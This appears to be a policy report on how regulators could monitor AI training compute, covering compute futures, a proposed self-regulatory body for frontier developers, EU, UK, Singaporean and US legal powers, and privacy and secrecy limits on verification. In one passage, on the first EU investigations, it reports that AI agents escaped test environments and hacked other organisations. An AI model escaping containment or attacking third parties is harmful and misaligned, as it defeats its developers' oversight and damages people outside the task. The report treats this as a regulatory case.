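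Some reports of a launch concern other products. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review when Kalshi, a US prediction market, already offered something similar. On 3 December, Compute Desk (2026), another index company, announced that its partner Perpetuals had opened trading in compute futures on a venue supervised by Cyprus's securities regulator. Compute Desk calls these the first compute futures on an EU-regulated venue, which may be correct, but they are separate from the American contracts that CME and ICE have been waiting to launch.

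The Cypriot contracts are open to professional traders and settle in cash against four indexes, one each for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips. Compute Desk builds the indexes from what it describes as verified private deals for large, reserved blocks of chips. The CFTC considers this part of the market the most valuable and the hardest to see. The reliability of the price depends heavily on how well Compute Desk verifies the deals.

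The CFTC received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Ornn wants the CFTC to apply existing law flexibly, according to principles, while keeping its protections against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). A policy group linked to the crypto exchange Hyperliquid wants case-by-case approval of "perpetual" futures, which have no end date, as well as standards for benchmarks, surveillance and risk controls (Srinivasan, 2026, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*).

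Both positions favour letting the market open under current law, as one would expect from businesses that hope to profit from it. They differ somewhat on how much the CFTC should settle in advance. Standards for benchmarks would at least require the CFTC to decide what evidence an index company must have for private deals.

### What futures surveillance would reveal

If these contracts begin trading in the United States, the CFTC's usual reports will show who holds large positions. Those positions could give a rough hint of a company's plans. For example, a developer that hedged the roughly 69 million H100-hours of a 10^26-operation run would need about 95,000 monthly contracts.

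But the same position might belong to a company that runs a chatbot, a bank that has lent to a data centre, or a trader who expects rents to rise. The developer could also sign a fixed-price rental contract instead of buying futures. Positions in a cash-settled market are therefore poor evidence that a training run is coming, and no evidence that one has taken place.

Records from the providers would be more useful. If the exchange's agreements covered individual rentals, those records might show how many chips of each type a provider had rented out, for how long and at what price.

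| Question | What futures surveillance could show |
|---|---|
| What does a chip-hour cost? | The price in deals that feed the index |
| How much capacity has a provider rented out? | Part of it, if the exchange's agreements cover this |
| Who holds large futures positions? | The holder, usually by the next business morning |
| Who rents the chips? | The customer, but only if the shared records include names |
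| Are the chips training a model, and which one? | Nothing |
| What do companies do with chips they own? | Nothing |

The CFTC also mentions data on "utilization", which in a rental market most likely means the share of a provider's chips that customers have rented. This could mislead readers who know the word from estimates of training computation, because utilization in the rental sense can be 100% while the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

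Rental records could still help a verifier with compute accounting. If a provider told an AI regulator it had rented out 20,000 chips but reported deals for 30,000 to an index company, it would have to explain the difference. A matching or lower figure at the index company would prove little, because an index includes only deals that fit its definition, and a company that uses its own chips doesn't rent them.

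### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

The other idea borrowed from finance concerns who should regulate AI developers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that brokers must join and fund. It writes and enforces rules for them under the SEC's supervision. The United States uses similar bodies for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how quickly the idea spread after Thomas proposed it in April. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body to begin work before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC and that the White House was reviewing it. The idea appealed partly because the government had just forced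 Anthropic to disable a new model and put similar pressure on OpenAI, then lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

In Thomas's design, membership would be compulsory for any organisation with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. A government supervisor could change that threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. It could also designate individual companies that had structured themselves to avoid the threshold. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical body in the Commerce Department, because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological dangers.

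The organisation would write most of the rules itself, but none could take effect without the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas includes this power because the members' best strategy would otherwise be to write only the minimum the law required.

### Examiners without an independent record

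Thomas describes enforcement as the least developed part of existing proposals, which don't explain who would check compliance. He proposes examinations like those in finance, in which staff would audit a developer's practices from data selection through training to monitoring after release. Even models meant only for the developer's own employees would have to pass safety tests before deployment. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal decisions would be rare, and a developer could appeal them to the organisation's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

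An examiner can learn things that power meters and bills don't show, such as whether a developer ran a safety test it had promised. Examinations therefore suit rules about how developers build and test models. They are a weaker check on how much computation a developer used, because the examiner would start from records the developer wrote.

Regulators can check a broker's records against the audit trail. Thomas's design has no equivalent for computing power, although its membership rule depends on the number of operations. A developer that reported 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the membership rule, and examiners would have no chip-hour data from its cloud provider to check that figure.

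Thomas does not ask compute providers to hand over such records, and nothing in his account of the Google, Hassabis and Bessent versions suggests that those versions include this requirement. Adding it would not change the basic structure. When examiners opened an audit, they could request the developer's rental records from its providers. They would not need a live feed or a permanent file on every cloud customer.

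### The charge on compute providers

In this design, compute providers serve mainly as a source of money. The organisation would collect a percentage of spending on computing power from them, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. Thomas prefers this to charging developers fees because it would make the organisation less dependent on any one developer, and because it would also raise money from the use of foreign and openly available models on American infrastructure.

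The rate could probably be very low. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million. The CFTC cites an estimate that the AI chips installed by the end of 2025 provide computing worth at least $430 billion a year. If half of that were subject to the charge, a rate of about 0.1% would pay for the engineers.

To collect the charge, the organisation would need to know each provider's revenue from computing, and would probably have to audit it, since a provider could pay less by understating it. The revenue figures would come from the same billing systems that record customers' chip-hours. But a total in dollars doesn't show how many chips any one customer used, so it would be of little use for finding a large training run.

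A charge on spending also works best when there is an invoice. Thomas does not explain how to value computing that a company supplies to itself. If the law left this out, companies with their own data centres would pay less than competitors that rent, but including it would require the organisation to have records of internal use, which would also help with verification.

Some cloud providers may also complain that the arrangement is unfair. A provider that doesn't develop leading models would pay for the organisation but have no vote in it, much like brokers with the stock market's audit trail.

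Thomas would also bar cloud companies from offering customers a foreign model unless the organisation had certified it. A cloud company can easily comply when it runs the model itself and sells access. But when a customer rents chips and installs its own software, the cloud company would have to rely on the customer's word or learn much more about the customer's work.

### Would the industry control its own regulator?

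One objection is that AI companies would write weak rules for themselves, or rules that favoured the largest of them and kept new competitors out. Thomas would address this through the organisation's design. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, compared with 12 independent and 10 industry members at FINRA. Developers would elect their representatives jointly, so no company would have its own seat, and they would not control the membership threshold. If the organisation failed to enforce its rules, the supervisor could punish it or act against a developer directly.

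Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals examined. That seems right where a rule burdens one company more than another. It is less convincing for rules that would heavily burden all of them, such as a long delay before releasing new models, because every member would gain from weak enforcement. In those cases the supervisor's power to step in would matter most, and Thomas expects the supervisor's attitude to depend on which party holds the White House.

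His method of choosing the independent members has a similar weakness. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent members. This should select people the companies respect, but it also lets the companies reject anyone they expect to be a tough critic.

The best argument for accepting these risks is that a government agency cannot usually pay engineers $1 million a year, and the president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will. Only the organisation's own board could remove its members. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same money and freedom to hire, but notes that it has never done so, though it has repeatedly given both to self-regulatory bodies.

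A full version would need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, shielded from antitrust law, and that the government buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. A body set up this way could start testing models fairly soon, but it could not make a cloud provider pay the charge or open its records.

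## What access does the law give regulators now?

Regulators can demand information from AI developers and from cloud companies, but usually under different laws. The EU's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers over developers. Most duties on cloud companies and data centres come from laws on finance, cybersecurity and electricity, which limit what officials may ask for.

### What the European Commission can demand from a developer

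A developer whose general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the current text of that part of the AI Act, gives the developer at most two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers normally know the size of a large run before they start it, so the second trigger can make the notice due much earlier. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the threshold in about three days. If the two weeks started only then, the total could be almost six times the threshold by the time the notice was due.

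Most developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that records how much computation and time training took, and give it to the Commission on request.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and it sets the deadline in each request. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it.

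A developer that refuses information or access, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* allows evaluators to request a model's source code and weights, and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for everything the developer's employees can see, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

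The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office may use the formal powers where those discussions are not enough. Such discussions probably get it information sooner than a legal dispute would, but outsiders can't easily tell what it has received.

### When the developer rents its chips

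The Commission's powers apply to the "provider" of a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, the AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A company that only rents out chips is therefore not a provider under the Act, although the cloud industry calls it one.

Suppose a developer declares that it used 8 × 10^24 operations on 8,000 rented H100s, and the Commission doubts the figure. The Commission can ask the developer for its cloud invoices, utilisation logs and the size of the model, but it cannot use Article 91 to get the matching records from the cloud company. The developer could authorise the cloud company to confirm the invoices, and a refusal might look suspicious, but the Commission would still depend on the developer for most of its evidence.

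Access to the hosting infrastructure doesn't fully solve this problem. The Commission addresses its request to the developer, which would then have to arrange access with its cloud provider. The implementing regulation requires the developer to ensure that technical or other constraints don't seriously impede the evaluation, so developers may need to add inspection rights to their cloud contracts. The machines that host a finished model may also differ from the ones that trained it.

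Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips and also offer their own models. The Commission can question them as developers about how they trained those models, including on their own hardware. But this power doesn't entitle the Commission to their cloud divisions' files on rival developers that rent chips from them.

### The first investigations

The powers were first used seriously after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Commission officials said both companies had told them before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

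The formal process took longer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received their answers on 24 November, almost four months after the companies had made the incidents public. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

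The early warnings seem to have been more useful for a fast response than the formal requests, whose answers are better suited to deciding who was at fault. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures against a developer, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. To use this power effectively, it would need to learn of the danger in time.

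The case also raises the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Developers can be required to notify the Commission of a large model earlier, as soon as they know the model will cross the threshold. If the courts read the research exemption broadly, the Commission might learn that a large training run was planned but have little power to ask what was happening during it.

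### Cloud companies that banks depend on

The EU does have strong powers over some cloud companies, but they are meant to keep banks, insurers and exchanges running when their technology fails. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU financial authorities directly supervise technology companies that the financial industry depends on.

In November 2025 they designated 19 such companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). A list from PwC Legal also includes IBM and the colocation companies Equinix and InterXion. Oracle is on the official list too. Of the main companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, only CoreWeave is not on the official list.

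One of the three authorities acts as "lead overseer" for each company. The legal text on EUR-Lex gives the overseer several ways to get information:

- It can ask for business documents, contracts, security audits and incident reports. A simple request is voluntary, but the company must answer a formal decision.
- It can examine and copy records and data, summon the company's representatives, and request records of telephone and data traffic.
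- It can enter offices and operation centres and seal rooms or records during an inspection. It normally gives notice, unless a warning would make the inspection useless.

If the company still hasn't complied after at least 30 days, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €200 billion, the maximum would be about €5.5 million a day, or €1 billion over six months. The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer of the same size would be €6 billion.

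The overseer may use these powers to demand only the information it needs for its duties under DORA, which ESMA's announcement *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes as promoting good management of technology risks. Without that limit, the powers would be enough to obtain a provider's chip-hour records. Inspections cover the systems that the provider uses to serve financial firms, so they would include a cluster running a bank's fraud checks but probably not one that an AI company rents only for training.

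DORA is also weaker outside the EU, where many of the largest training clusters are. An overseer can inspect a foreign site only if the company consents and the host country has not objected. But a designated foreign company must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, partly so that the authorities can enforce penalties, according to the explanation reproduced in Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022).

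When an inspection finds a problem, the overseer issues recommendations rather than orders. The company has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. The overseer can make an inadequate reply public and, as a last resort, national authorities can require banks to stop using the service. That threat works because banks are valuable customers. An AI regulator would need a different sanction for a provider whose main customer is the developer under investigation.

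Cloud companies must also report some incidents without being asked. Under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, cloud providers and data-centre operators must warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A customer who secretly trained a large model would not trigger this duty, because the service would be working normally.

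### Registers of data centres in Britain and Singapore

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centres an essential service regulated by Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to the government's *Data centres* factsheet, its data centre rules would cover sites with at least 1 MW of power for computing equipment, or at least 10 MW if a company uses the site only for its own needs.

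Operators would have to register with Ofcom within three months of coming under the rules, report significant incidents and near misses, and answer requests for information. Ofcom could inspect sites, interview staff and impose fines, including daily fines. As introduced in 2025, the bill sets a deadline of 24 hours for the first notice of an incident and 72 hours for a full report, and caps fines for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

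The basic registration would contain names, addresses and contact details. From this, Ofcom would know who to ask about a site, but not how many AI chips it holds. The government could add items through secondary legislation, so it might be able to require a chip count without a new act of Parliament, as long as it could justify this on grounds of security or resilience.

Because the threshold is higher for companies' own sites, an AI company could run nearly 10,000 H100s for its own use without having to register. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten months.

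None of this was in force in mid-November 2026, because the bill was still before Parliament. A House of Lords committee criticised it as too weak eight days before a major vote was due, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Even after the bill passes, ministers will need secondary legislation to apply the duties to data centres. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Until the data-centre duties start, cloud companies in Britain must report serious incidents to the Information Commissioner under rules from 2018.

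Britain is also trying to get information by agreement. In October 2026 the government published a Data Centre Covenant, which offers "strategic" sites faster grid connections if they meet five tests. The security test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre (Legal 500, *Power For A Promise*, 2026). The covenant is voluntary (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026), but developers badly need grid connections. The government expects Britain to need 6 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centres today. Most of those sites don't exist yet, so conditions on new connections could eventually cover much of the country's AI computing.

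Singapore has gone further by licensing cloud companies directly. A law passed on 7 October 2026 covers cloud and colocation sites of at least 10 MW, as well as providers that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from renting computing infrastructure or platforms to users in Singapore. The maximum penalty for most breaches is S$1 million or 10% of the company's turnover in Singapore, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* adds that most major data centres will also have to report cyber incidents. These duties concern outages and security, not what customers compute, but a licence gives the regulator a direct relationship with the provider, which the EU's AI Act does not.

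### American rules that never took effect

The United States came closest to requiring reports on AI computing specifically. Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, how they protected their model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

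In September 2024 the department proposed detailed rules for these reports. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they were doing or planned to do within six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. Asking about plans made sense because a company could complete a run on a large cluster between two reports, but would normally have planned it long before. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rules.

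The January 2024 proposal on customer checks would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep details such as payment sources and internet addresses. If a provider learned that a foreign customer might be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 15 days. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, under which serious violations can be crimes.

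Unlike the European laws above, this plan would have required providers to report a particular use of their chips, but only what they knew about it. The plan was not final when Trump revoked the 2023 order. The identity checks rested partly on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so a later administration would still have part of the legal basis for reviving them.

California's legislature also tried to regulate compute providers. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the chips involved. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers rather than compute providers. Developers must report critical safety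 incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### Export controls and remote access

American export law has a gap for rented chips because it mainly controls what crosses a border. A seller needs a licence to sell a restricted chip to a Chinese company, but if the company rents the same chip in Malaysia, only data cross the border.

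In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that, under existing law, a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer will train a model for a company based in China or certain other countries, for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The provider has to judge for itself whether it needs a licence. The department receives no information unless the provider applies for one or comes under investigation.

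In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the department's authority to foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. The bill would let the department write rules but would not itself provide data, so the records the department obtained would depend on the licence conditions it chose. The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, not who logs in to them.

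The federal government has relied on agreement and pressure to get access to the most capable models. In June 2026 the White House called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine these models before release. The government was also pressuring Anthropic and OpenAI over new models around that time, so companies had good reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. But the government was negotiating access to finished models, not to cloud providers' usage records. Outsiders also can't easily assess this kind of arrangement, because no published rule settles what a company has to hand over.

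### Energy reports and live power readings

Data centres already report their electricity use for reasons unrelated to AI. Since 2024, EU rules have required sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report annually to a European database. The reports include total energy use, the share used by computing equipment, water consumption and reused waste heat. National law sets the penalties. The public sees only combined figures for each country and the EU.

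The threshold is low enough to include a site with roughly 500 H100s, so an AI regulator could use the database to find sites worth asking about, but not to find a training run. A run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s would need about 7 GWh, around 8% of what the site could use in a year, and a busy month of answering users could use the same amount. The report would also arrive late, since a run that ended in January 2026 would be part of a total due in May 2027.

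Grid operators need much fresher data because a large site that suddenly switches off can disturb the whole network. Under EU Regulation 2017/1485, large consumers connected directly to the transmission grid normally have to send the grid operator their power draw in real time. They also submit their expected consumption for the next day and update it when plans change.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new sites of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power use in an emergency. The same organisation has the live data and can act on it within seconds, as with exchanges that monitor trading as it happens.

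The law already requires this live measurement of an AI data centre, and the centre's operator doesn't necessarily control the meter. The measurement could be valuable to a verifier, though grid equipment that takes one reading a second might be too slow for the detection method Kimpson and colleagues simulated. A grid operator would also need legal permission to pass the readings to an AI regulator.

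### Does any regulator see workloads live?

None of these regimes gives regulators live data on workloads. The only continuous feed goes to electricity grid operators, and it shows how much power a site draws, but not what its chips compute or for whom.

| Regime | Data | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer's notice of a large model, documents, access to the model | Notice within two weeks; the rest on request | Safety of AI models |
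| DORA | Records and inspections of 19 technology companies | On request | Keeping finance running |
| NIS2 | Significant incidents at cloud providers and data centres | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Cybersecurity |
| UK bill, not in force in mid-November 2026 | Register of sites, incidents, answers to Ofcom | Three months to register; 24 and 72 hours for incidents | Security and resilience |
| Singapore's 2026 law | Licensing of large sites and cloud providers, with separate incident reports | On licensing and after incidents | Security, resilience and energy efficiency |
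| US order of 2023, revoked | Training plans, safety tests and large clusters | Quarterly, under the 2024 proposal | National security |
| US customer checks, proposed in 2024 | Foreign customers training certain large models | Within 15 days of learning of it | Preventing cyberattacks |
| US voluntary framework | Models before release | By agreement | National security |
| EU energy reporting | Energy, water and waste heat for each site | Yearly | Energy efficiency |
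| EU grid rules | Power draw at the grid connection | Live, to the grid operator | Stable electricity supply |

The European regimes could together provide more information than any one of them does alone. The Commission can ask a developer which cloud companies it used, financial supervisors can inspect many of those companies, and the energy database lists many of the sites. But the Commission has no general right to use the financial supervisors' powers for its own inquiries. To check a developer's chip-hours against a cloud company's records, it would need either the company's cooperation or a new legal power over compute providers.

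## What limits do privacy, secrecy and security set?

A new law could give regulators the cloud records they cannot demand today. American courts would probably accept a duty to report usage totals, but a duty to decrypt customers' files would be much harder to defend. Even usage totals can reveal a company's plans, and a regulator that collected them from every large cluster would hold data worth stealing.

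### Records that a customer leaves with a company

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since Katz v. United States (1967), courts have held that the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a judge's warrant for such a search.

Under the third-party doctrine, this protection is weaker when the customer has given the information to a company. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. Smith v. Maryland (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials, but not to the conversation itself.

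*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, applies the third-party doctrine to cloud computing. Chip purchases and usage logs resemble the numbers dialled from a phone, because the provider records them for its own business. The government could therefore probably demand them without a warrant. Code and training data are more like what is said on the call. If a customer encrypts them and keeps the key, even the provider cannot read them, and Lu argues that this supports a reasonable expectation of privacy.

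When Lu wrote, no court had settled the question for data stored in the cloud. One federal court had compared encrypted files to items in opaque containers. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu cites the reply that outsiders can learn a language but cannot guess a modern key. Courts also disagree about whether a customer who accepts the terms of service has consented to a search.

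The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has since strengthened the case for protecting content. Police investigating a robbery had obtained location data from Google for phones near a Virginia credit union. The Court held that this was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours and users had turned on the tracking themselves. It compared the location records to emails and documents that a user "reasonably views as his own" although Google stores them.

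Chip-hour totals look different, because the provider produces them for billing and they don't trace anyone's movements. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), Miller and Smith are still good law, though they cover less and less of modern technology. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court also held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon notes. But in Chatrie, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt small amounts of protected data. If judges decided that detailed telemetry deserved protection, a regulator could not get around it by asking for only an hour of data.

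Providers also have rights. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before being penalized for refusing. A live feed would raise a similar problem, since the provider would have no chance to object before each piece of data was sent.

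### Searching on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment binds the government, so a provider may search its own machines for its own reasons, but the amendment can apply if the law requires the search. Lu relies on cases about images of child sexual abuse. In a 2020 case, also called United States v. Miller, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it compared customers' files with known images. The law required Google to report any such images it found, but did not require it to search for them.

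The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal likewise required providers to report only the foreign training runs they knew about. Lu expects that a provider with a duty to inspect training data would be much more likely to count as a government agent, in which case its searches would have to meet constitutional standards.

Workload classification opens no files, but it infers private activity from outside readings. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house. That decision depended mainly on the special protection of the home, so a power meter at a data centre would probably be easier to defend.

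A training classifier's alert would, on its own, be a poor legal basis for opening a customer's files. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open a file without a warrant if software flagged it and no employee had looked at it. One court that allowed this relied on the accuracy of Google's matching against known images, and a training classifier is far less reliable than that.

### Could a law require a way in?

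The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, but under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the government can make businesses disclose information that is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu expects a duty to report names, payments and chip-hours to pass this test. The 2024 proposal was more open to a First Amendment challenge because it would also have required providers to report a model's potential use in cyberattacks, which they would have to judge for themselves.

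Confidential computing creates a bigger problem, because a provider that cannot read its customers' work would have to write software to break its own protection. Lu argues that requiring this would be compelled speech, since courts have recognised some code as expression and this code would contradict the provider's public promises of privacy. The government would then need to show that the requirement was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a general backdoor would fail this test, as it would expose many innocent customers while malicious ones could add their own encryption.

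This part of Lu's argument is weaker than the part about searches. The court later withdrew its decision in one of the main precedents, Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice (1999). Another precedent, Junger v. Daley (2000), concerned encryption code in an academic setting, not a company ordered to write software. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to help unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way to unlock it before the courts resolved the issue.

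Lu recommends avoiding the dispute by limiting reports to objective usage figures and transaction data, and limiting which companies have to report. She also favours technology that shows the regulator only whether a customer complies. She accepts that a regulator with less information will be less effective.

### The same records under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people. An administrator's name and login times are therefore personal data, but the number of chips a company rents normally is not. Training data and chatbot conversations may contain details about millions of people who have never dealt with the cloud provider.

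European law has no general third-party doctrine, so personal data stay protected after a customer hands them to a company. A law can still require the company to pass them on if the requirement serves a public interest and is proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep traffic records on practically everyone, even though the records did not include the content of communications. A reporting duty for a few very large customers would be easier to justify than one for every account.

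The EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive protects company information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is kept secret through reasonable steps by its holder. The size of a planned training run could easily qualify. However, the directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities, so secrecy affects how an authority must handle the data more than whether it can get them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only what is strictly necessary, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it.

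### What a rival could learn from chip-hours

Suppose a developer normally rents 20,000 H100s but rents 100,000 from 1 to 29 March. A rival that saw only the daily chip count could guess that a large training run had just ended and that a new model might follow within months.

The rival could also roughly estimate the model's size using only a bill and published figures. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed about 10^26 operations. If the developer used as many training tokens per parameter as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B (about 39), the formula operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens gives roughly 660 billion parameters. Varying utilisation from 20% to 60% gives a range of about 460 to 800 billion.

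| What the regulator receives | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Hourly chip count for each customer | When the run started and ended, its approximate size, and any breakdowns |
| Monthly total for each customer | The approximate size and the month |
| Notice that a customer has passed 10^26 operations | That a very large project exists, and roughly when it passed that level |
| Yearly signed answer that no model exceeded a limit | Little beyond compliance |

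Replacing the customer's name with a number, as the stock market's audit trail does, would do less to hide the identity of a large cloud customer. Only a handful of companies rent 100,000 chips, so most people in the industry could guess which one it was.

### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Daley expects a similar conflict over AI, where "every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information".

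Daley draws on the contrast between missile silos and biological weapons in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter may be used to make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspecting it may reveal valuable commercial processes. A training cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work.

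As AI systems get better at analysing data, a state may share less for fear of what a rival could infer from it. The rival is then less sure of the state's compliance and demands more access, which increases the original fear. The rival can also store the data, so the state has to consider what better systems might find in it years later.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic and argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The strongest support for this comes from designs that release only a derived answer, such as the traffic fingerprints of Cankaya and colleagues. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another such design, an auditing environment that releases only a final disclosure. It relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, and would switch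 to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

These designs weaken Daley's claim, because a well-built one could check more jobs without revealing much more about each. But yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions. Suppose it knows that a run took between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and can ask whether the total exceeded any number it picks. Ten questions, each halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, would give it the total to within 1%. If it asked every day whether the run had passed a fixed limit, it would learn the date on which that happened. Both sides would need to agree on the questions and their timing in advance.

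Zero-knowledge methods also have technical limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that assesses an employee's fitness for work from medical records that the employer should not see. Ideally, the employer could check the conclusion quickly without learning anything about the records. The paper cites results showing that quick checking has limits for some computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy is not required.

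The conflict between verification and secrecy is hardest to avoid when a check fails. An honest operator with a hardware fault would have to show more of its records to clear itself, while a dishonest one would cite secrecy to refuse. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He doubts that anyone has shown this to work against a hostile state. Filterability seems more achievable for a domestic regulator, which companies can take to court if it misuses their data.

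### A single store of live data

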